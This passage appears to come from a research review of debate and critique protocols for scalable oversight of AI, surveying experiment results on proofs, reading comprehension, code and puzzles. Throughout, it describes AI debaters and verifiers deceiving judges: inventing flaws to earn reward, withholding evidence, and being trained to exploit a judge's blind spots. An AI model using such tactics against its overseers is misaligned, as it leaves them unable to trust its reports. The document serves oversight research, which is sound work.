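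Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that when a proof deserved 0, the verifier could earn full reward by giving it 0 for a flaw it had made up. They trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. They then trained a model to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. About a quarter of the model's possible reward depended on assessing its own proof honestly, so it earned more reward by admitting an error than by hiding it.

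Adding the meta-verifier as a second level of checking raised the average quality of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's accuracy in predicting the proof's score stayed the same. The improvement in the critiques is somewhat uncertain, because the meta-verifier rated them and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it.

The second level also helped label new proofs. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every critique that reported a flaw. If it confirmed enough of the harshest critiques, the proof received their score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received full marks. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two training rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The finished system scored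 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90, but this result does not show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison that relied more directly on experts. They trained one verifier with rewards only for correct verdicts and another with rewards for sound reasons as well. A separate model judged the reasons by comparing them with an expert's notes on the same proof. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the first verifier rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones and the second rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. Rewarding sound reasons did improve the verdicts here, though by fewer than five proofs. The judging model also relied on expert notes, which would not exist for work beyond what experts can check.

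An experiment that scores only a critic's final verdicts can make the critic look better than it is. In the same study, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the expert's.

More checking at the first level helped too. Kong and colleagues had their final verifier read each proof eight times and accept it only if it judged the proof valid every time. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, but slightly more valid proofs were rejected too. Like Wen and colleagues' votes, in which more people do the same job, this adds checking without adding a level.

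In debate terms, a proof followed by a critique makes two turns, and the meta-verifier acts as the judge, deciding whether the critique is valid. The meta-verifier writes out its objections, but they go unanswered. This is enough for many flawed proofs. Shao and colleagues observe that checking a flaw that has already been found is easier than finding it. Neither study tested a third level or measured how accuracy varies with the number of exchanges a proof would need.

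Some flaws might take more than one critique to resolve. For example, a critic might object that a proof skips a step, and the author might reply that a standard argument fills the gap. They would then need to settle whether that argument applies. Kong and colleagues found that 88% of the invalid proofs GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete structure, and they suggest that catching such errors requires examining the argument as a whole. If so, these proofs would be the best ones for testing whether a reply from the author, and an answer to that reply, help.

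## Reading comprehension with the text hidden from the judge

Until recently, most debate experiments used questions about short stories, not proofs. The usual source is QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, many of them science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The question writers had read the whole text. Other people then answered the questions, some with unlimited time to read the text and some with only 45 seconds. Most of the hurried readers got the questions in the hard subset wrong, while readers with unlimited time got about 89% of them right. Debate researchers usually keep two of the four answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one.

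Stories make it easy to create an information gap. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael calls stories a common proxy, since repeatable tests of oversight are hard to find.

### Judges who could skim the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the whole story, the quotations and both arguments. In a second condition they saw the story and the quotations without the arguments, and in a third they saw only the story.

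On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments, so adding the arguments did not help. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignore them.

The "single turn" in the title refers to one round of two turns. The writers worked independently, so neither side replied to the other. Parrish and colleagues suggested that this might be why the arguments failed to help, and that debate might need several rounds.

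When the group announced the result on an online forum, commenters also suspected that the debates lacked depth. One wrote that debate research had too few good tasks that need more sophisticated protocols, and that QuALITY now looked like one. They strongly suspected that longer debates could handle the questions, though the debates might have to become quite complicated.

Another commenter had run debates about a short story and no longer expected such debates to work reliably. Many disputes were about whether the text implied something it never stated, and the debaters often couldn't say why they thought it did. They relied partly on general expectations about stories and partly on style and word choice, without knowing which details had persuaded them. More rounds cannot fix this, because the honest debater has no further reasons to give. Even so, this commenter guessed that the debates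 in the new study just lacked depth.

The group then added a second round. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, paid ten writers to attack the existing arguments, which made four turns. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's worry about displeasing its masters and said the masters were probably bounty hunters. The writer who replied pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quoted a line in which the masters want to question and examine the passengers.

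Judges now had up to five minutes for each decision and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after one round of arguments, and 72.2% after two. The differences were not statistically significant. The result was similar when judges had a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

One extra round was therefore not enough to make debate useful, although judges had plenty of room to improve. But these judges also needed an opponent less than most judges do, because in the one-round study they could click on a quotation to see it in the story and check for themselves whether a writer had quoted it out of context.

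### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did not let judges read the story. Its 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Each statement could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. After each round, the judge could ask questions, continue the debate or end it.

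Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. If debate had no real advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. The researchers had planned this as their main comparison, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because they ran only 154 debates and 96 consultancies.

Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. The researchers scored judges on the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who said "50–50" and stopped immediately would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges would on average have scored better by answering "50–50" immediately than by questioning a consultant.

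Consultants revealed 5.8% of the story and debaters 3.5%, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had withheld key evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

Michael and colleagues give three possible reasons why they succeeded where the 2022 studies had failed. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always risked a reply. Judges could also ask questions, and they could no longer skim the story. Because the researchers changed all three at once, their result doesn't show how much the extra rounds contributed.

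Their analysis of mistakes does suggest that replies matter. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong (about six), the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. But to know whether stopping early made judges less accurate, we would also need to know how often they stopped after one round and were right.

The group also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found no clear difference between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was poor at finding new evidence, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

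### Language models as debaters

Earlier attempts at the AI company Anthropic had a similar weakness, because the models failed to engage with their opponents. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) therefore dropped replies. Claude 2 wrote one argument for each answer without seeing the other, and a judge who couldn't see the story read both.

He trained the debater to persuade the judge, and the judge to pick the right answer. On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, who saw only the question and the two answers, stayed at about 67%. So the judge gained about ten points from reading the two sides, even though neither side could refute the other. Guessing would score 50%, so the second judge could infer a good deal from the wording of the questions.

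Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran three-round debates. Both debaters wrote at the same time in each round, making six turns in total. For every statement, GPT-4-Turbo produced 16 drafts, and the researchers used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% without help. Model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%, respectively.

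Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. Questioning is therefore less likely to explain Michael and colleagues' better results, at least if human and AI debaters answer questions in similar ways.

Khan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from one to six, using 400 questions and several model judges. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo kept its high accuracy as rounds were added, while the weakest judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became significantly less accurate after the second round. The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments because a debater needs at least three to criticise its opponent and then defend itself.

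GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest judge, did worse with extra rounds, which suggests poor debating or poor judging. If the questions about the stories had been deep and the debaters and judge competent, it should have gained the most from those rounds, as Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did in mathematics.

The researchers suggest that the dishonest debater became more persuasive over time, while the honest one failed to find the best quotations. But in another of their tests, GPT-4-Turbo rated the drafts in each round and found the dishonest debater's less convincing as the debate went on. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5-Turbo handled long transcripts poorly.

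Human judges might use extra rounds better than model judges do. Of the 16 who answered a survey, seven said more than three rounds would be useful, and none usually decided after the first. In consultancy, extra rounds did help the model judges, possibly because asking more questions made them less inclined to agree with the consultant.

Engels and colleagues later also ran debates on QuALITY and found that performance changed with the models' general ability in much the same way as on their main set of questions.

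### Seeing both sides without a reply

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) measured how much debaters gain from being able to answer each other. They trained a fairly small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to argue about QuALITY stories before a judge based on GPT-4-Turbo. The table shows the judge's accuracy in four formats, averaged over different stages of the debaters' training.

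| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Two speeches for each answer, judged separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Two speeches for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | The same, except that each second speech can reply to the opponent | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points. Seven came from showing the judge a case for each answer, first separately and then side by side. Only the other two could have come from the debaters' replies to each other, and even those may have another cause, because the debaters had trained against opponents and the consultants had not. Arnesen and colleagues think training with an opponent may discourage tricks that work only when no opponent is there to expose them.

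In a separate test, they cut debates from two rounds to one, which removed every reply. The judge was just as accurate.

This doesn't prove that replies are useless on these questions. Arnesen and colleagues point out that either the debaters were failing to refute each other or the judge was failing to benefit. One of their transcripts suggests that the debaters were failing. They disagreed about whether a family was travelling to colonise planets or to make money. In the second round, each accused the other of misinterpreting a character's words, and a judge who can't see the story learns little from two nearly identical accusations.

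Replies might help judges more when the debaters are better. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments on a scale from 1 to 5. The student debaters scored 2.5 and GPT-4 scored 1.6. But nobody has run double consultancy with the students, so we don't know how much their replies help.

The next table puts the main results in order of date and converts rounds to turns. All accuracies are percentages.

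| Debaters and judges | Judge's view of the story | Turns | With debate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, human judges (2022) | 90 seconds | 2 | 72 | 73 with quotations only |
| Writers, human judges (2022) | 5 minutes | 4 | 72 | 75 with quotations only |
| Students, human judges (2023) | Hidden | 5.4 on average | 84 | 74 with consultancy |
| Claude 2, trained model judge (2023) | Hidden | 2 | 78 | 67 without help |
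| GPT-4-Turbo, human judges (2024) | Hidden | 6 | 88 | 78 with consultancy |
| GPT-4-Turbo, model judge (2024) | Hidden | 6 | 76 | 54 with consultancy |
| Llama 3, trained model judge (2024) | Hidden | 4 | 77 | 75 without replies |

The three experiments with model judges gave 78% with two turns, 77% with four and 76% with six. They used different questions, debaters and judges, so the slight fall means nothing, but the results show no sign that longer debates help. Hiding the story matches the change from failure to success better than debate length does. Debates helped judges who could see only quotations, including in the format without replies, but did not help judges who could skim the text.

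### A quotation as a certificate

Suppose the question is whether a captain knew that his ship was damaged. Alice quotes him: "She won't survive another landing." A program confirms that the line is in the story, and the judge can decide in seconds. The quotation is a certificate, like the list of switch settings that proves a machine can run.

It is less reliable, though, because a quotation can mislead. If the captain was talking about somebody else's ship, Bob can quote the previous sentence to show this, which makes two turns. Alice might then quote a later line in which the captain says his own ship is in the same state, which makes three. Such disputes tend to end quickly because each reply quotes a short passage that the judge can read directly.

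Some claims do need an opponent to test them. One quotation could disprove the claim that a story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation could prove it. If Alice makes the claim and a competent Bob has no counterexample, the judge has good reason to believe her. This is a real alternation, since Alice's claim covers every line in the story, but it takes only two turns. Similarly, Michael and colleagues think their debaters quoted less per round than consultants because a claim gained credibility when the opponent could not refute it.

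Khan and colleagues tested how much of the benefit came from quotations by letting debaters use only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge did worst with arguments alone, because dishonest debaters could invent things. It did much better with quotations alone than with both, so on these questions the debaters' own arguments mostly helped the dishonest debater. Of the 16 human judges in the survey, 13 said they relied mainly on quotations. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations (67% of those cases).

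The certificates were also short. An average story has 27,700 characters, so 3.5% of it is only about 970 characters, or fewer than four quotations of the maximum length. They were this short even though Michael and colleagues had removed questions that one or two sentences of the story could answer, to prevent a single quotation from settling the debate.

Success on QuALITY therefore shows that two opposed advocates bring out evidence that a single advocate may hide. This is useful for oversight because a future AI system could also mislead people by choosing what to show them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. But success on QuALITY is weak evidence about whether more alternations let the same judge settle harder problems. The theory predicts that extra rounds add little once a short certificate is available, so the flat results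 across rounds here don't count against the theory.

A gain from extra rounds would not have been good evidence for the theory either. In Michael and colleagues' format, each round allows replies but also reveals up to 500 more characters of the story. After 56 rounds, the debaters could have quoted an average story in full, and the judge could have ignored their arguments. To separate the effect of replies from the effect of extra text, researchers would have to allow debaters the same total amount of quotation however many rounds they had.

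Researchers chose QuALITY for reasons other than its depth. Khan and colleagues recommend it because its long stories contain plausible quotations for both answers. On many other tests, their models conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer.

The format didn't require the debaters to narrow the dispute either. Under the plan that Radhakrishnan followed, the judge reads the whole transcript and doesn't have to focus on a single disputed point. The planners accepted that this could make some questions take a great deal of effort to settle and others impossible to settle.

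### Evidence spread over many passages

Depth might matter more when no passage is decisive. Suppose Alice says that a woman in a story resents her sister, and cites ten passages that each double the odds that this is true. If the passages are independent, they turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. If all ten describe the same quarrel and the other nine add no evidence beyond the first, the odds are only 2 to 1. The judge can check every quotation and still not know which figure is closer.

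The commenter who had run debates about a short story described this difficulty. An honest debater has to judge how much each quotation adds and show that the quotations don't just repeat the same evidence. Bob might say that five of the ten passages come from one argument at dinner. Alice might reply that two of them describe an older grievance, and Bob might dispute her reading of those two. Each answer raises a new question about the text, as in a task with a nested verification structure.

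Short debates would cut this off. If each passage is 150 characters long, Alice needs six statements just to quote all ten under Michael and colleagues' limit on quotations, more than twice the number in their average debate. Raising the limit would solve that problem without extra rounds, because she could list all the passages at once. Bob could then attack the one whose importance she had most exaggerated. The dispute would still be only a few turns deep unless the meaning of that passage depended on other disputed passages. For example, whether a compliment is sarcastic may depend on whether an earlier apology was sincere.

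It is unclear how many QuALITY questions are like this. Of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, 26% involved an answer that was hard to show with quotations, and 14% involved an answer that readers had to infer well beyond the text. Judges got 12% of debates wrong, so these are about 3% and 2% of all debates. But the researchers labeled only the mistakes, so these figures leave out any such questions that judges got right.

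Michael and colleagues warn that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition or a pattern learned from many examples, may have no short explanation. More rounds would help only if the debaters could work out why they believe what they do. If they can't, as the commenter found with implied meanings, the honest side may lose however long the debate lasts.

QuALITY's readers rated how much of the text each question required, and debate researchers have used these ratings to discard the easiest questions. They could also use the ratings to test whether extra rounds of debate help more on questions that depend on many passages than on questions that depend on one.

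## Weaker judges who see everything

If the judge can read everything the debaters can, the debaters have to help with the reasoning, as they do in the theorems, rather than by finding quotations. Such tests are therefore more likely to show a benefit from extra rounds, provided the questions are deep enough.

### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article. In five, everyone saw the same text, and the questions covered school and college subjects, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, simple mathematics and formal logic. The last task used images, which everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

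When only the debaters had the article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But judges who could read the article did better still, without any debate.

On the five text tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate beat consultancy but did not reliably beat the judge working alone. Debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, less accurate. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. They note that Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters as strong as itself, whereas oversight has to work when the judge is weaker than the debaters.

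They also introduced open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it chooses and the other has to argue against that answer. On the same five tasks, the first debater chose the right answer 84% of the time. Judges caught wrong answers much more often than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more right ones.

One round worked as well as three on these tasks. It also made no significant difference whether the debaters wrote at the same time or one could read the other's statement first.

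The logic puzzles suggest why. Each gives some rules and facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and two chains of reasoning. The researchers made the wrong chain by turning true statements into their opposites, so a debater can refute it by pointing to one bad step. Kenton and colleagues read 12 of these debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong side. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often failing to recognise that the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw.

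Another group repeated the mathematics test with 100 grade-school problems, seven debating models and four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge working alone. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Each debater made only one statement, so the experiment did not test whether replies help.

### Debate behind consultancy

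In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported a study in which the debaters wrote their own answers instead of defending one of two given answers. One task was to write Python functions, which a program tested. The other was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as the judge.

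The study had 16 conditions, combining two tasks, two pairs of models, one or two proposers, and two ways of choosing speeches. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 conditions, about the same in four, and better in one. In that one, a single GPT-5-mini proposer worked on the grid puzzles, with each speech chosen as the best of four drafts, and the judge was right 80.1% of the time with debate and 75.0% with consultancy.

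In nearly every condition, a judge who saw only the proposed answers did at least as well as one who also read the arguments. With two GPT-5-mini proposers on the Python task, the judge accepted 30% of wrong answers after seeing the answers alone, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both proposers were wrong, the judge gave the right verdicts 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

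In their later study, Elasky and colleagues blamed the 90% figure on faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, which can make a judge look wrong for accepting good code. Those problems cannot explain all 11 losses, because only eight of the 16 conditions used the Python task, so at least three losses came from the grid puzzles.

### Gains from a single critique

The later study used harder problems, with 976 from programming competitions and 120 from ARC-AGI-2, a more difficult version of the grid puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic then decided whether to agree with it. The baseline was open consultancy.

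Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. These are 2*a* / (2*a* + *e*) and 2*r* / (2*r* + *e*) respectively, where *a* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *r* is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and *e* is the total number of mistaken verdicts.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 54 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the 40 wrong ones makes 26 mistakes and has a macro-F1 of 0.71. If a critic helps the judge reject ten more wrong answers, the score rises to 0.83, so a gain of 12 points here means catching another quarter of the wrong answers.

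Macro-F1 was 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy in three of the five pairings, and not significantly different in the other two. Most of the gain came from better verdicts on wrong answers. One of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions, because the judge then did better with consultancy.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairings on competition mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight pairings, with the debater named before the judge. The full debate has six turns: the answer, the critique and two rounds of rebuttals. The short debate stops after the critique.

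| Task and models | Answer alone | Consultancy | Short debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Grids, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
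| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes for debate, including gpt-oss judging mathematics. But gpt-oss did just as well there when it saw only the answer. Against this stricter baseline, debate clearly helped in four pairings.

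Rebuttals changed the score by no more than two points in seven of the eight pairings, and lowered it by five points in the eighth. They also changed few individual verdicts. On the grid puzzles, the Gemini judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 119 of the 120 problems.

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject about equally often, which could make debate look better than it is. The researchers replied that plain accuracy rose by about 11 points in both grid pairings and by 7.6 points for the stronger Qwen pairing on code. The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree is not really an opponent, so the format amounts to an elaborate way of grading. The researchers accepted that their debates were not adversarial.

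### Two conditions for success

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critique instead of trusting it.

The debaters in all five original pairings were better at checking answers than at finding them, but only three pairings succeeded, so this advantage is not enough. The successful pairings differed from the others in how the critic compared with a judge who saw only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was either slightly worse than that judge or only 0.7 points better, so it could offer almost no help.

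To see whether judges checked the critiques, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and label whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. No person checked these labels. In the successful pairings, judges had done so in 78–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

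One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's code rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Judging the code alone, the Qwen3.5-35B judge ran the examples from the problem and accepted the code. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried the code with three nodes and a total of three, found that the tree it returned had a total of five, and rejected the code.

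In another problem, the right output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic named this input in its last speech. The gpt-oss judge incorrectly wrote that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the two conditions is thin, because both failed in the same two pairings and the study therefore can't show whether each matters separately. The June results also cast doubt on how independently the successful judges were checking. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of answers of a given kind that it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it. A judge that does check can still be steered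 by the debaters, for example when it runs only the test cases they supply. Judges did this for 35–70% of the wrong programs they accepted.

### How weak the judge should be

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that had been debating. When it saw only the programming answers, the larger judge had a macro-F1 of 0.801, compared with 0.661 for the smaller one. With a full debate, the two judges scored 0.837 and 0.833. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell from 14 points to about three. The critic seems to have limited the debate scores, since a better judge scored about the same with the same debates.

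Judges can also be too weak, as Gemma 7B was in 2024. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern when Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar science and technology for three rounds. Without added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy after reading the debates. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

People did better, with their accuracy rising from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy brought no improvement. They started below 50% partly because the researchers had chosen about half of them for their mistaken beliefs about the topic. Since the questions were structurally simple, the improvement does not show that people could follow a long chain of disputed claims.

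### Letting the debaters agree

Debaters with fixed positions have to keep arguing even after one realizes the other is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative based on human mediation. In each round, two models look for the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed assumption or step. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and then the judge gives a verdict.

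The researchers used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They used 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests. On each question, the two models in a pair had disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
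| Five rounds of debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models, with no replies | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Random guessing between the two answers would have scored 50%, so judges who saw a debate were no better than chance at picking the right model. They did better when neither model could reply to the other.

Disagreement resolution did better, but the judges contributed little. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judges then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. Always choosing the stronger model's first answer would have scored 64.6%, although a supervisor may not know which model is stronger. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons when the researchers balanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time.

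The method also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves, from wrong to right in 50% and from right to wrong in 36%. A dishonest model that stuck to its answer could probably exploit a partner that changes its answer so often. Jiang and colleagues say debate is equally vulnerable to dishonest models, but in debate an honest model cannot be talked into giving up the right answer. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the method's advantage also disappeared when the judge was stronger, and debate scored about three points higher.

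### Shallow tasks or weak players

Rebuttals should add little on Elasky and colleagues' programming task, even with ideal players, because one failing input is enough to refute a wrong program. The same is often true of the grid puzzles, where a critic can show that the proposer's rule fails on one of the examples.

A third turn could still help if the critic raised a false objection. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that lowered a counter. The proposer pointed this out, and the critic repeated its faulty trace. A judge who can trace the program does not need the proposer's reply, but a weaker judge might.

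False objections were too rare in most pairings for rebuttals to matter much. On the grid puzzles, critics objected to a right answer in fewer than 2% of debates. On code, the figure was 3.0% for gpt-oss, 3.5% for the stronger Qwen pairing and 10.7% for the weaker one. In the weaker Qwen pairing, where rebuttals could help most, they reduced wrongly rejected programs from 11.4% of all cases to 7.5% but raised wrongly accepted programs from 11.1% to 14.9%. The rebuttals made the judge accept more programs without making it better at telling good code from bad, which suggests the judge was weak.

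The critics were weak too. In the five original pairings, they agreed with 22–53% of the proposer's wrong answers. The rules did not let them change their verdicts, so later rounds could not bring out the objections they had missed. Across right and wrong answers together, the critic agreed with the proposer in 67–82% of debates, which left nothing to rebut. A critic rewarded only for finding flaws would have had a stronger incentive to keep looking for them.

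Both explanations therefore hold for this study. The tasks were too shallow for ideal players to need rebuttals, and the remaining mistakes came largely from critics who missed flaws and judges who misjudged critiques. So a flat result was likely whether or not the theory describes real debates.

The expert-level questions are harder to classify. Some may depend on one wrong formula and others on several disputed steps, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure which. Since their judges did worse with replies than without them, weak players are the more likely explanation there.

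Researchers could separate the two explanations on code by replacing the critic with a script. For each wrong program, the script would provide an input from the hidden tests on which the program fails, along with the correct output. For each correct program, it would report finding no such input. The judge could run the program on the provided input instead of tracing the code by hand. If the judge's verdicts were then nearly perfect after two turns, the task would be shallow for that judge, and any errors in the original debates would come from the players. If the judge still made many mistakes, it would be too weak to show a benefit from more rounds.

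The same models would then need to debate problems that require three or more turns. If rebuttals helped on these problems but not on the programming task, the programming task was too shallow. If rebuttals made no difference on either, but scripted debaters could lead the same judge to the right verdict, the models were too weak to use the extra rounds. Researchers should also test judges of different strengths, since a rebuttal helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 mathematics study, which trained its debaters.

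## Debaters optimised or trained to win

Elasky and colleagues told their models to debate but gave them no reward for winning. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a training method, in which a model debates copies of itself and learns from the verdicts. They hoped that training would reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that both players would then tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Training would also have to be stable, because debaters that became honest and stopped meeting lies might forget how to refute them, then lose to the next debater that lied.

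### Why the reward matters

A judge can look reliable until a model is trained to win its approval. Suppose a judge catches 95% of a model's wrong answers but accepts any answer that claims to match the official solution. A model not trained to persuade the judge rarely makes that claim, so a test would barely reveal the weakness. A model rewarded for favourable verdicts may make the claim by chance, be rewarded, and repeat it until the judge accepts nearly all its wrong answers. An opponent who points out that nobody has seen an official solution would make little difference to the judge's accuracy in the test but a large difference during training.

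Debates between untrained debaters can therefore understate the value of a critique or a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made little or no difference, but they do not conclude that rebuttals would be useless in training.

Training also changes the purpose of the later turns. In their August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues plan to use only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob may lie as long as his attacks improve her answers. They compare him to a defence lawyer, who defends clients whether or not they are guilty. They expect developers to rely on AI judges, because people cannot read fast enough to rate agents whose attempts run to millions of tokens. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

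*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether people can judge accurately when debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Early training results were encouraging. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges of QuALITY debates became more accurate as debaters trained, but not as consultants trained. However, they assigned each debater its answer, so training could not improve the answers. In three studies from 2026, the proposer chose its own answer.

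### Searching a tree of possible debates

Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing a model's weights. For each question, the researchers built a tree of debates:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution.
3. The proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
4. The judge reads each finished debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is right. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes the proposer's score.

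They then worked backwards from the rebuttals. For each critique, the proposer favours the rebuttals with the highest scores. Given those rebuttals, the critic favours the critiques that leave the proposer with the lowest scores. Finally, the proposer favours the solutions that score highest after these critiques and rebuttals.

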